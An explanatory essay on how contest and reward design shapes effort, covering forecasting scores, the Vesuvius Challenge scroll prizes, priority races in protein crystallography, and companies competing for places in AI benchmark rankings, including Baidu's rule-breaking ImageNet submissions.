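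Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on data from past competitions, including one in which 1,683 people answered 50 questions. They ranked these people on between 5 and 40 of the questions and found that WOMAC scores predicted accuracy on ten other questions better than ordinary scores did. A second competition, with 304 people and 58 questions, gave a similar result. This suggests that WOMAC needs fewer questions than ordinary scoring to identify good forecasters. But those contestants weren't trying to win under WOMAC's rules. If they had been, someone with information the leading forecasters lacked might have kept it out of their forecast, because a forecast that departs from the leaders' average loses points even if the outcome proves it right.

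### Stanford's contest to predict AI results

AIMS, a Stanford group that studies how to measure AI, opened its Predictive AI Evaluation Competition on 1 September 2026, with a deadline of 30 November. Teams wrote programs to predict whether an AI system had answered a benchmark question correctly. The organisers calculated a separate Brier score for each AI system. A program that always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

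Each submission was scored on a fresh draw of up to 1,000 recorded answers, which made it hard to fit a program to the test data. Exaggerating every forecast would have been hopeless if the answers had been unrelated, but they were related. If an AI system attempted a question three times, each attempt counted separately, and a team that misjudged a system's general ability would do badly on many of that system's answers at once. A team could therefore still gamble by rating a little-known system very high or very low.

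Scoring each program on a fresh draw of answers also adds luck. If two teams submitted the same program, and it correctly gave every answer a 70 percent chance of being right, their average scores on separate draws of 1,000 answers would differ by more than 0.005 over half the time. That could easily change the order of the leading teams. Running every program on the same answers in the final scoring would avoid this.

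The contest's rewards give teams less reason to gamble than a single cash prize would. Every team that submits an entry becomes a co-author of the paper on the results, whatever its rank. Rank still matters, because the top teams present their methods at a workshop and the paper lists them in a separate tier of authors. The top ten must publish their code to appear in the final ranking, so anyone can run the winning program on new data and check whether it won by luck.

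## The Vesuvius Challenge: duplicated work and prizes for sharing progress

Stanford's contest makes its leading teams publish their code at the end. The Vesuvius Challenge, a contest to read Roman scrolls that a volcanic eruption turned to charcoal, also paid contestants to publish code while its main prize was still open. The organisers wanted to prevent duplicated work, which is common in contests because rivals keep their methods secret and tend to pick the same method. Their rules seem to have worked well in 2023, when contestants had to solve several separate problems before anyone could read a scroll. By late 2026 contestants shared good tools, and many were using them on the same patch of papyrus.

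### Reading a scroll without opening it

The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 buried a library of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum, near Pompeii. Hundreds survive, but they fall apart when anyone tries to unroll them. Brent Seales, a computer scientist at the University of Kentucky, and his team spent two decades developing a way to read them from X-ray scans. After scanning a scroll in three dimensions, researchers trace the crumpled layers of papyrus through the scan and flatten them, a step called segmentation. A machine-learning program then looks for ink on the flattened surface.

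In March 2023 Seales and two technology investors, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, released scans of the scrolls and offered more than $1 million in prizes. The largest prize was $700,000 for reading four passages of 140 characters each by the end of the year, with at least 85 percent of the characters legible. Most of the organisers thought the chance of success was below 30 percent, according to Vesuvius Challenge (2024).

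The organisers also feared that a single large prize would lead to hoarding, because a team that published a useful tool could lose to a rival who used it. So about every two months they awarded progress prizes, usually of $1,000 to $10,000, and contestants had to publish their code or research to win one. Netflix had also required its yearly winners to explain their methods, but the Vesuvius prizes were smaller and much more frequent. Some winners used the money to pay for computing or to work fewer hours at their jobs.

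The organisers hired a full-time team to do the segmentation and gave the flattened segments to every contestant. They had considered offering prizes for segmentation, but nobody had found ink in a complete scroll yet, so nobody could tell a good segment from a bad one, and paying by area would have rewarded careless work. Segmentation is also tedious and takes a long time to learn, so the people doing it needed guaranteed pay. Sharing the segments prevented a lot of duplication of manual work that cost more than $100 per square centimetre.

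Casey Handmer, a contestant, studied these segments and noticed a crackle pattern that formed letters. Luke Farritor, a student in Nebraska, trained a program to find more of it. Hundreds of teams in a $100,000 Kaggle contest had built programs to detect ink on loose fragments, where photographs showed the actual ink. Their programs failed on the rolled scrolls until Youssef Nader, a doctoral student in Berlin, adapted them. Scientific American reported that in October 2023 Farritor won $40,000 for reading more than ten letters in an area of four square centimetres, and Nader won $10,000 for coming second. In Vesuvius Challenge's *First word discovered in unopened Herculaneum scroll* (2023), the organisers linked to both men's code while the $700,000 was still to be won.

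Farritor and Nader then teamed up with Julian Schilliger, who had won three prizes for segmentation software. Their entry revealed 15 columns of a Greek text about pleasure, roughly 5 percent of the scroll, and won the $700,000. Three other teams received $50,000 each.

It's hard to say how much of this the prizes caused. Seales's team had already written the basic software and shown that scans could reveal ink on fragments. The publicity might have attracted capable people even without a large prize. The claim that hoarding would otherwise have prevented success comes from the people who designed the rules, though the winning team did combine methods that its members and others had published.

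### What contestants have read and won since

The organisers offered another grand prize in 2024 for reading 90 percent of four scrolls, but their list of awards shows no winner. In June 2026 they announced the first complete reading of a scroll in Vesuvius Challenge's *An entire Herculaneum scroll has been read for the first time* (2026). The scroll is the surviving core of a larger one, with about 22 columns on 1.4 metres of papyrus, and seems to be a Stoic work on ethics. The organisers presented the reading as their own research and list no prize for it. They also recovered the title of another scroll, *On Gods*, Book 8, by the philosopher Philodemus.

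On the same day, *Cercetători din Italia oferă o recompensă de un milion de dolari* (Jucan, 2026) reported a new $1 million prize. Vesuvius Challenge's *Open Prizes* offers $800,000 to the first team to unroll a whole scroll digitally and make it readable by 25 June 2027, and $200,000 to the next three teams. A team may use at most eight hours of human input to unroll the scroll, so the prize is mainly for automating what the hired team did by hand.

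By late November 2026 the organisers had paid out $2,199,250. The totals below come from adding up the awards in Vesuvius Challenge's list of winners:

| Purpose | Total |
|---|---|
| 2023 Grand Prize, including runners-up | $850,000 |
| Progress prizes for tools, code and data | $619,250 |
| First letters, ink or title found in a scroll | $370,000 |
| Two Kaggle contests | $300,000 |
| Faster segmentation, 2024 | $60,000 |

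Five $50,000 prizes from October and November 2026 make up most of the third row. Each went to the first team to find ten letters within an area of four square centimetres on a scroll, or part of a scroll, that nobody had read before.

### Why too many teams enter

In 1979 the economist Glenn Loury modelled companies racing for a patent. Each company pays for research that may succeed at any time, and the first to succeed gets the whole reward. An additional company makes an early invention more likely but reduces the others' chances of winning, a loss it has no reason to consider. As a result, too many companies enter if anyone can. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz studied similar races in 1980.

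For example, suppose each team would take 24 months on average to solve a problem, and is equally likely to succeed at any moment however long it has been working. The first success would take about 81 days on average with nine independent teams, and about 73 with ten. The tenth team brings the solution forward by only eight days, but it has a one-in-ten chance of winning. If the prize is $1 million, it will enter at any cost up to $100,000.

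Likewise, in the earlier example of laboratories competing for $100,000, the fifth to enter expects about $13,400 from the prize but adds only about $8,200 of expected benefit. The other $5,300 or so comes out of the first four laboratories' expected winnings.

This argument assumes that the reward is about as large as the benefit to society. If a sponsor offers much less than a solution is worth, too few teams may enter. That is quite possible for the scrolls, because the public gets the texts and the organisers can't sell them to recover the prize money.

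### Why teams choose the same method

Even the right number of teams can duplicate one another's work. Suppose that method A has a 50 percent chance of working and method B, independently, has a 30 percent chance. Teams that use the same method succeed or fail together, and successful teams split the prize. If one of two teams has chosen A, the other faces this choice:

| Second team's choice | Its expected share of the prize | First team's expected share | Chance that the sponsor gets a solution |
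|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| B | 22.5% | 42.5% | 65% |

A team that switches to B wins the whole prize if B works and A fails, and half if both work. Each outcome has a 15 percent chance, so the team gets 22.5 percent of the prize on average, slightly less than if it stayed with A. Both teams therefore choose A, although the sponsor would much prefer them to split up. Switching would mostly benefit the other team, which would no longer always have to share the prize when A works.

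In *Inducing Variety*, Letina and Schmutzler (2019) studied the same problem with a continuous range of methods. Two contestants each choose a point on a line from 0 to 1. The ideal method lies somewhere on the line, but nobody knows where, and a contestant's result is worse the further their method is from it. With a fixed prize, both choose the middle, because a contestant who moves away from it leaves the rival closer to the ideal more than half the time. If every point is equally likely to be ideal, the method they both choose is on average 0.25 away from the ideal. If they had chosen 0.25 and 0.75 instead, the closer method would have been on average 0.125 away.

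Letina and Schmutzler propose a bonus for winning by a clear margin. The sponsor announces a low price and a high price. Once everyone has seen the results, each contestant asks for one of the two, and the sponsor buys whichever result is better value for money. A contestant can get the high price only if their result is worth more than their rival's by at least the difference between the two prices, and someone who has copied a rival's method never has such a lead.

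In the two-method example, a team that switches to B gives up 2.5 percent of the prize on average and has a clear lead 15 percent of the time. A bonus of just over a sixth of the prize, or about $16,700 on a $100,000 prize, is therefore enough to make it switch. The bonus raises the sponsor's expected payment from $50,000 to about $73,300, which is worthwhile if a solution is worth more than about $156,000. The sponsor could also keep its expected payment at $50,000 by offering a prize of about $68,200 and a bonus of about $11,400, provided both teams would still enter.

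The bonus avoids the dispute over quality that Taylor's fixed prize was meant to prevent. The sponsor pays the higher price only when the better result is worth the extra money to it, so nobody has to prove in court how large the winner's lead was. However, the model assumes that contestants can see each other's results before they name a price. Letina and Schmutzler knew of no contest that had used such a bonus.

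Crowding can also produce some variety. With ten teams in the two-method example, seven would use A and three would use B, and each would expect 6.5 percent of the prize. But nobody would try a third method with a 5 percent chance of working, because a team using it would expect less than 3 percent of the prize. Letina and Schmutzler likewise find that larger contests with a fixed prize produce some variety, but too little. They add that contestants will choose different methods if they disagree about which is promising. Contestants probably did disagree in 2023, when some looked for crackle in the scrolls and others began with loose fragments.

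In their model, a second prize makes duplication worse when there are more than three contestants. This counts slightly against the prizes for second, third and fourth place in the 2027 contest, though those prizes may persuade more teams to finish.

### An experiment on sharing

Contestants who can see each other's work can avoid repeating it, but they can also copy it. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested the effect of sharing on 733 TopCoder members. Participants had two weeks to write a program for Harvard Medical School that identified the gene segments making up a DNA sequence. The researchers divided them at random into three groups of similar skill. In one group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the end. In another, everyone could read each program as soon as its author submitted it. The third group worked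 in secret for the first week and openly for the second. All participants could see the scores.

Each group competed for $1,000 a week. In the secret group, the people with the five best programs won all the money. In the open group, the top five won half, and the other half went to people whose earlier programs the top five said they had used.

| | Secret until the end | Secret, then open | Open throughout |
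|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Sharing reduced effort even though half the prize money rewarded sharing. Participants in the open group also reported working fewer hours, an average of 10 compared with 14 in the secret group. They often read one another's programs, and the good ideas spread. The top tenth of the open group scored at least 94, compared with at least 47 for the top tenth of the secret group. But the typical participant did no better in the open group than in the secret one.

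The open group tried fewer approaches partly because it had fewer active members; both groups produced about 0.6 different approaches per person. But individuals in the open group also experimented less and concentrated their submissions on approaches that were already scoring well. That was a good choice on this problem, but on another the group might have settled early on an approach that could never produce the best result.

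Each arrangement had only one group, so a single brilliant idea could explain much of the difference in the best scores. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that the higher quality under open sharing may not generalise, and are more confident in the trade-off between effort and reuse. The Innovation Growth Lab concludes that sharing during a contest is more useful when an effective solution already exists, and that disclosing solutions only at the end may be better when none does.

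### Did the rules put everyone on one path?

By that standard, the Vesuvius organisers should have been wary of sharing in 2023, since nobody had yet read a word inside a scroll. But the experiment had a single task, and the programs for it were substitutes, whereas reading a scroll required several tools that made one another more useful. A segmentation program helped people looking for ink by any method, so sharing it didn't force them all to use the same one.

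The Vesuvius rules were also less strict than the experiment's. Contestants who thought their method was too valuable to reveal could keep it private and forgo the progress prize. A $10,000 prize offsets a drop of about 1.4 percentage points in the chance of winning $700,000, while Farritor's $40,000 offset a drop of 5.7 points. People who don't expect to win the main prize are therefore more likely than the leaders to share code for a small prize. The larger prize for the first letters was better suited to getting a leader to publish a method before the final months.

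The objection that sharing lets others free-ride is stronger in 2026. Domenico Russo received $5,000 for each of two versions of a program that detects ink, and most entries for the first-letters prizes, which pay $50,000 each, now use the later version. In Boudreau and Lakhani's open group, half the money went to people whose code the winners had used. The Vesuvius organisers have no such formula, but they favour tools that other people use and now also guarantee $20,000 a month for the best contribution. They rewarded more than 30 contributions in October alone, so they have had no obvious shortage of tools so far.

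There is clearer evidence that contestants are following one another. Henderson and Nicolardi (2026) report in *Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000 years* that the organisers received 25 submissions for one half of a broken scroll. Several showed exactly the same area, and some teams found seven, eight or nine of the ten letters required. Liam Warner and Nicola Bodill won the $50,000 prize with a slightly clearer image, in which the papyrologists could agree on two more letters. Henderson and Nicolardi thank eight other teams that had worked on the same segment, none of which shared the prize.

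Some of this repetition was useful. In 2023 the contestants had all read the same area, and their similar results helped convince the judges that the programs weren't detecting letters that weren't there. Sharper scans later confirmed the winning text. But agreement between teams is weaker evidence when they all use the same ink-detection program, because their results may share its mistakes.

The current rules also make it harder for teams to avoid duplicating one another's work. Progress prizes favour early publication, but anyone who finds letters must keep them secret until the organisers announce the award. A team can therefore spend weeks on a patch where others have already read eight letters. The organisers could publish the number of entries for each scroll, although a high number might attract more teams by suggesting that the scroll is readable.

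The organizers could also pay more for scrolls that nobody has attempted. Separate prizes for each scroll already encourage teams to spread out, but the prize is $50,000 for every scroll, so teams have reason to crowd onto the easiest one. As in the two-method example, a modest bonus could be enough to move some of them to an unattempted scroll.

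## The race to publish protein structures: rewards for being first

The organisers of the Vesuvius Challenge could reduce crowding on a scroll by changing the prizes. Academic science is also crowded, but no sponsor can change its rules. Under the priority rule, the custom of crediting a discovery to whoever publishes it first, scientists constantly compete for recognition, which later helps them get jobs and grants. The size of the reward depends on thousands of separate decisions by editors, readers and hiring committees. The best evidence on how this contest affects research comes from structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The most promising projects in that field tend to produce the worst-executed work, and scientists who come second lose much less than they expect.

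### Why the first to publish gets the credit

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957). A scientist who publishes a result lets everyone use it and keeps only the right to be known as its discoverer. Merton wrote that property rights in science "become whittled down to just this one: the recognition by others". He argued that quarrels such as Newton's with Leibniz over calculus come from the value science places on originality, not from the vanity of particular scientists. There are many occasions for such quarrels, and Merton later collected 264 cases in which people had made the same discovery independently.

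Partha Dasgupta and Paul David explained the priority rule in economic terms in *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994). Outsiders can't see how hard a scientist works, so it makes sense to reward results, as in Taylor's argument for fixed prizes. The rule rewards discovery and disclosure together, because a scientist can claim the credit only by publishing. They also argued that the runner-up gets so little because, once the first paper is out, a second team can't prove that it would have finished without reading it.

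### Does the rule spread researchers out?

Some philosophers think the priority rule also directs researchers to sensible projects. Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that ambitious scientists may divide themselves among methods better than scientists who care only about the truth. In the earlier two-method example, method A has a 50 percent chance of working and method B a 30 percent chance. If ten researchers each back the method more likely to work, they all choose A, and the chance of a solution is 50 percent. If they want credit instead, they split seven to three, as the prize-seeking teams did, and the chance rises to 65 percent.

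Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), defended the harsh treatment of runners-up, arguing that the rule suits science because a second discovery of the same thing adds little to what society already has. If everyone whose method worked got full credit, all ten researchers in the example would go back to A.

These arguments assume that there are enough researchers (with only two, both chose A) and that they have a fair idea of each method's chances. The credit must also be roughly in line with the value of the discovery, or too many will enter, as in Loury's patent races. Finally, the first result must be good enough that a second would add little. This is the most doubtful assumption, because scientists who fear a rival may publish before their work is ready.

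### When to publish

Charles Darwin complained that naming a species after its first discoverer put "a premium on hasty and careless work". Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2017) modelled this incentive in *Researcher's Dilemma*. In their model, researchers make breakthroughs in private and decide how long to develop them before publishing. Waiting improves the paper but gives a rival time to publish first.

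Suppose two researchers have the same idea on the same day. A careful paper takes a year and is worth 100 units of credit, while a hasty one takes six months and is worth 75. The first to publish gets all the credit, and chance decides who is first if they choose the same schedule. If both are careful, each expects 50 units, but either could get 75 for certain by rushing while the other is careful. If both rush, each expects only 37.5, and the published paper is worse.

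Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, added the choice of project. In their model, two scientists first decide how much to invest in starting a project, without knowing whether the other will start it too. One who succeeds then chooses how long to work, *m*. Apart from a discount for delay, the expected reward is

*P* · *Q*(*m*) · [π*a* + (1 − π)*b*].

Here *P* is the project's potential, *Q*(*m*) the quality reached after working for *m*, and π the chance of finishing first. The first team keeps a share *a* of the project's value and the second a smaller share *b*. Potential multiplies the whole expression, so by itself it gives no reason to hurry. But scientists invest more in starting projects with higher potential, which makes a rival more likely and so gives them a reason to hurry. The model therefore predicts that the projects with the most potential will have the lowest-quality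 work.

### Measuring haste

Most structural biologists in the period studied used X-ray crystallography. They grew a crystal of the protein, exposed it to X-rays, and built a model of the protein's shape that fitted the resulting pattern. Spending more time on the crystal or the model can produce a better structure. Since the late 1990s, most journals have required authors to deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that keeps each one confidential until publication, or for a year if no paper appears.

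Hill and Stein studied 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein in the archive. They compared structures near the top of the range of potential (the 90th percentile) with structures near the bottom (the 10th):

| | How they measured it | High potential compared with low |
|---|---|---|
| Potential | Citations predicted from facts known beforehand, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein | – |
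| Competition | Whether another team had deposited a near-identical structure before the first one became public | About 10% in a race, compared with 6% |
| Speed | Time from the X-ray experiment to the deposit | About two and a half months shorter |
| Quality | An index of three technical measures | 0.7 standard deviations lower |

The quality index combines the sharpness of the X-ray data, the number of physically unlikely angles in the model, and the model's fit to data that the scientist didn't use to build it. The archive calculates or checks all three, so scientists can't inflate them. The measure of speed is weaker because it leaves out the time spent growing crystals.

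The quality gap could arise because important proteins are harder to work on, but adjusting for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, reduced it by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also compared ordinary laboratories with structural-genomics groups, which are publicly funded to fill gaps in the archive. These groups published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories, so they had less reason to worry about being first. The quality of their structures also fell as potential rose, but by only about 0.3 standard deviations, and the groups spent slightly longer on high-potential structures.

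The remaining 0.4 standard deviations are Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the harm from competition. This could be too low if the structural-genomics groups were also racing a little, or too high if important proteins were especially difficult for ordinary laboratories, which tended to choose different proteins from the structural-genomics groups.

Structures that ended up in a race were only 0.02 standard deviations worse than the rest, a statistically insignificant difference that fits the theory less well than other results. Hill and Stein argue that the archive shows only races in which both teams nearly finished, whereas scientists hurry because of rivals they imagine. They therefore compared human proteins, which attract more competition because of their medical uses, with proteins from other organisms. The comparison implied that the extra competition lowered quality by 0.2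 standard deviations, provided that human proteins don't differ in some other way that affects quality.

A survey experiment supports their explanation. Of 309 structural biologists, those told that a hypothetical project would probably appear in a leading journal put the chance of a rival at 72 percent, compared with 57 percent for those told to expect a middling journal. In a second question, those told that a rival was very likely said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that one was unlikely. They also planned slightly fewer checks (3.4 percent fewer overall), with larger drops for repeating key experiments or adding new ones. Admitting to a shorter schedule is easier than admitting to careless work, so the survey may understate the drop in checks.

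### What haste costs

A rough structure may be enough to work out what a protein does, but designing a drug to fit the protein takes more detail. About 35 percent of the ordinary laboratories' structures were not detailed enough to meet a suggested threshold for drug design. Other scientists often solved the same protein again, and the best later versions closed about three-quarters of the quality gap. But they took an average of 4.1 years to appear and usually required a new crystal and a new experiment.

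Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at $120,000 per structure. The lower figure counts only the roughly 19,000 repeats that clearly improved on earlier structures, and the upper figure counts all 55,000. The upper figure is probably much too high, since scientists also solve a protein again to see it attached to another molecule. Neither figure subtracts the benefit of having the first structure a few months earlier. But even the lower figure is substantial for a single field, and the improvements it counts contradict Strevens's assumption that a second success adds little.

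Haste does less harm when others can build on unfinished work. In 1960 the ornithologist Charles Sibley published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 species of bird. If he had rushed out a survey of half as many, someone else could have added the rest without repeating his work.

### What second place costs

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the same archive to measure the loss from being scooped, meaning that a rival publishes the same result first. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which a second team had already deposited its structure when the first team's became public. The second team had therefore finished without seeing the winning structure, which Dasgupta and David thought a runner-up couldn't prove.

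Winners had an 88 percent chance of publishing, and second-placed teams' chance was only 2.6 percentage points lower. Second-placed teams had a 26 percent chance of reaching a top-ten journal, compared with 32 percent for winners, and got 21 percent fewer citations over five years. So the winner of a typical race got 56 percent of the two papers' citations, far from winner-take-all. Winners were somewhat more likely to come from leading universities, but adjusting for that and other differences barely changed the results.

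Most of the loss came from journal editors' decisions. When both papers appeared in ranked journals, the second got 16 percent fewer citations, but only 4 percent fewer after adjusting for the journal. Papers on structures released within a month of each other did equally well, while a delay of eight months was associated with a loss of about 50 percent, though teams that took so long may have had other problems.

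A laboratory's reputation could matter more than publishing first. A well-known laboratory that beat a lesser-known one to publication got 65 percent of their combined citations, while a lesser-known laboratory that beat a well-known one got only 46 percent.

Coming second mainly affected the careers of newcomers. Over the next five years, second-placed scientists with at most seven years of publishing experience were 12 percent less likely than winners to publish any biomedical paper, and got 34 percent fewer citations for their later work. More experienced scientists who came second got 16 percent fewer citations than winners. Over ten years the effects were smaller and too imprecise to rely on.

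Teams that learned of a rival's success before depositing their own structure could still change their plans. They spent 1.4 years longer on their projects than teams that learned of it after depositing, added more structures, and wrote more about what the protein did. They were also more likely to use a known structure as a starting point for their own. Some of the losing teams' effort therefore went into new work instead of duplicating the winner's.

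### Scientists fear the wrong odds

Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project, and got 822 responses. The last column below covers races similar to that scenario, where the loser learned of the rival early and at least one paper appeared in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*.

| | Scientists' estimate | All projects or races | Similar races |
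|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance that the second paper still gets published | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost by the second paper | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Scientists may have been counting rivals whose work overlaps in ways the archive doesn't record, which could explain part of the difference in the first row. The difference in lost citations is harder to explain away.

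That mistake could be enough to cause a race. The table below returns to the two researchers choosing between a careful paper worth 100 and a hasty one worth 75, and shows what one of them expects to get:

| Share of credit left for second place | Both careful | Hasty, rival careful | Careful, rival hasty | Both hasty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 75 | 0 | 37.5 |
| 41%, as scientists expect | 70.5 | 75 | 41 | 53 |
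| 79%, as in the archive | 89.5 | 75 | 79 | 67 |

Whatever the rival does, rushing is better in the first two rows and taking care is better in the third. Better information would not stop all rushing, because even in the third row, rushing would be better if it reduced the paper's value by less than about a tenth.

### Does this carry over to machine learning?

The survey experiment in *Race to the Bottom* also covered fields from ecology to optics, though not machine learning. Scientists in most of these fields responded to competition much as structural biologists did. Hill and Stein expect the same pattern wherever researchers agree on which problems matter, coming second means losing a lot, and quality depends more on steady work than on sudden breakthroughs. A shared task meets the first condition almost by design, because it gives everyone the same problem to work on.

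The second condition is less certain. Most structural biologists rarely or never circulate a paper before a journal publishes it. Machine-learning researchers usually post a preprint, a paper that no journal has yet reviewed, and that is enough to establish priority. If credit works as it does for proteins, two preprints that appear a few weeks apart should share it fairly evenly. But a preprint doesn't have to satisfy an editor, so a team can claim a result before running all the checks. A shared task also records the exact time of every entry, so a tiny lead can decide the winner, as a 20-minute lead did in the Netflix Prize.

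The harm from hasty work depends on how easily others can repair it. If a machine-learning team releases its program, someone else can easily run a missing comparison, as with Sibley's birds. But if the mistake is in an expensive training run, the next team may have to start again, as with a poor crystal.

In July 2025 two companies raced to announce that their AI models had reached gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI said on 19 July that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems. Former medallists had graded the answers for OpenAI. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, after the Olympiad's graders had marked its answers. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the company had waited because the organisers wanted independent experts to verify results first and the students to get their recognition. OpenAI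 said an organiser had asked it only to wait until the closing ceremony, which it had done. Both models had worked under the contest's time limit, so the hurry affected only how the results were checked and announced.

Computer-checked proofs remove part of the problem, because a hasty proof that passes the check is still correct. But the explanation can lag behind the proof, as it did with Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

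### Making second place less costly

Some journals now offer scoop protection, meaning they don't hold a rival's recent paper against a submission. eLife stated such a policy in 2017 and PLOS Biology in 2018. Most of a scooped paper's citation loss comes from which journal publishes it, so editors can remove much of that loss. The most prestigious journals could help the most but seem the least willing, since about 90 percent of the scooped papers they published were already under review when the rival's result came out.

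In *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (2021), Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan tested the idea in a simulation. Rewarding priority led simulated scientists to run smaller and less reliable studies, and giving more credit to second papers reduced the effect. Making each study harder to start also helped, presumably because scientists then had less to gain from running many small ones. Faster journal decisions could make matters worse by letting scientists benefit sooner from hasty work, which is a reason for caution about preprints, since they are faster still.

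Scoop protection might also reward copying. The Protein Data Bank offers a solution, because a dated, confidential deposit shows that the second team finished before it could see the winner's structure. Machine-learning researchers could do the same by depositing a dated copy of their results and code with a third party. Editors could then protect teams that worked in parallel without protecting imitators.

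Crystallographers once had a stronger remedy, which was that they usually left a protein alone after another scientist announced having grown crystals of it. This works well in Hill and Stein's model because the uncertainty is in whether a team can get started, so a second team adds nothing once the first has done so. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. A similar custom would be risky where success remains uncertain after the first step, as in much of machine learning, because one slow or mistaken team could hold up everyone else.

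Any of these remedies could also reduce effort. As in Lazear and Rosen's tournament, a smaller gap between first and second prize would discourage useful work as well as haste. Telling scientists how little they lose by finishing second would have the same drawback. But it would be cheap, and newcomers have the most to gain from it, since they have the most to fear from losing a race and are the least likely to have lost one before.

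## Public rankings of AI models: competing on a measured score

Unlike scientists, who race to publish first, companies that build AI models compete mainly for a high place in public rankings. These rankings order models by their scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) or by people's votes. A high place usually brings no cash prize, but it can attract attention, customers and investment. Economic theory predicts that such a contest will draw effort away from qualities the score doesn't measure. Developers do tailor their entries to the score, though their models have kept some distinct strengths.

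### Baidu and the ImageNet limit

ImageNet was a shared task in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each photograph, and the organisers counted an error if all five were wrong. Between the yearly contests, a team could submit predictions for the 100,000 hidden test images to a server for scoring at most twice a week. In May 2015 the Chinese company Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58 percent, ahead of Google's 4.82 percent. The organisers then found that Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months, when the limit allowed about 47. They told the company not to submit for a year, and Baidu dismissed the team's leader.

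Extra submissions let a team pick its luckiest version, much as contestants can overfit Kaggle's public scores. If 200 equally good versions made unrelated errors, the lowest measured error rate would be about 0.18 percentage points below the true rate by chance alone, which is three-quarters of Baidu's lead over Google. Versions of one program make many of the same errors, so Baidu probably gained less than that from luck. The team broke the rules for a lead of a quarter of a percentage point, even though no cash was at stake.

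### What a place in the ranking is worth

LM Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, ranks models by votes. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) describes how the site turns these "battles" into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each model a score that predicts how often it wins. On LM Arena's scale, a model with score *A* beats one with score *B* with probability

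1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead over another wins 64 percent of the votes between them, and a model with a 10-point lead wins 51.4 percent. Each vote is again a lottery contest, with each model holding 10^(score/400) tickets. Luck decides many single votes but mostly averages out over thousands. After 10,000 votes between two models, the better one is almost certain to finish ahead even if its lead is only 10 points. The ranking is therefore closer to an all-pay auction, in which slightly greater effort wins for certain.

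Companies advertise their rankings. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) cites an Alibaba Cloud announcement that its model Qwen2.5-Max had secured top rankings in Chatbot Arena. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, cite evidence that higher-ranked models get more commercial use. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found that models within 150 points of LM Arena's leader handled 70 percent of the observable traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Good models would attract customers without a ranking, so neither finding shows how much a high ranking is worth by itself.

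### What the score leaves out

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued that many employers pay a fixed salary instead of paying for measured results because most jobs include several tasks, and only some are easy to measure. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend more time preparing pupils for the test and less on making them curious. When the two tasks compete for the same hours, an employer who needs both may do best to reward the measured one weakly or not at all. They assume that people will do some of the unmeasured work without extra pay.

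Suppose a team has 100 hours to improve an AI model. An hour spent on a new method adds one unit of real quality and one point to the score. An hour spent fitting the test, for example by training the model on questions in the same style, adds three points and no quality. Customers pay the team $100 for each unit of quality, and the ranking brings in a further sum for each point:

| Value of a point | An hour on a new method earns | An hour of fitting earns | Points gained in 100 hours | Quality gained |
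|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $140 | $120 | 100 | 100 units |
| $60 | $160 | $180 | 300 | None |

The team switches to fitting the test when a point is worth more than $50. The higher reward triples the gain in score but eliminates the gain in quality. A real team would shift more gradually, because the easiest ways to fit a test run out first. A point is worth most when rivals are close, as in Lazear and Rosen's tournament.

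### Creative and mechanistic effort

Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, model a contest with a similar problem. Contestants can put in creative effort, such as designing a new algorithm, or mechanistic effort, such as trying thousands of settings automatically. Creative effort is more productive for abler contestants, while mechanistic effort is equally productive for everyone and becomes more productive with better AI tools. The sponsor wants creative effort but sees only the score, which both kinds of effort raise with diminishing returns.

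To isolate the effect of competition, Qiu and colleagues compare each contestant with the same person working alone, who still benefits from a good score but has no rivals to beat. They define performance manipulation as doing more mechanistic work in the contest than alone without doing more creative work. The weakest contestants do this because mechanistic work is already the easiest way for them to raise a score, and the prize gives them a reason to do more of it. Stronger contestants increase their creative effort as well. Even the strongest, who would do only creative work alone, may add some mechanistic work if the prizes are large enough, because each new idea is harder to find than the last.

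AI tools can make the scores uninformative. When the tools are weak, everyone needs to do some creative work, which is easier for able contestants, so they get better scores. Above a certain threshold of AI capability, mechanistic work is so productive that even the most able contestants do no creative work. All contestants then find the work equally hard and aim for the same score, and only luck separates them. In a range below that threshold, scores still identify the strongest contestants but no longer distinguish among the weak. The 2026 KDD Cup may have been in this range, since nearly all the entrants used AI but research ideas reportedly still set the best teams apart. A sponsor can raise the threshold by setting problems that depend more on diagnosis and judgment.

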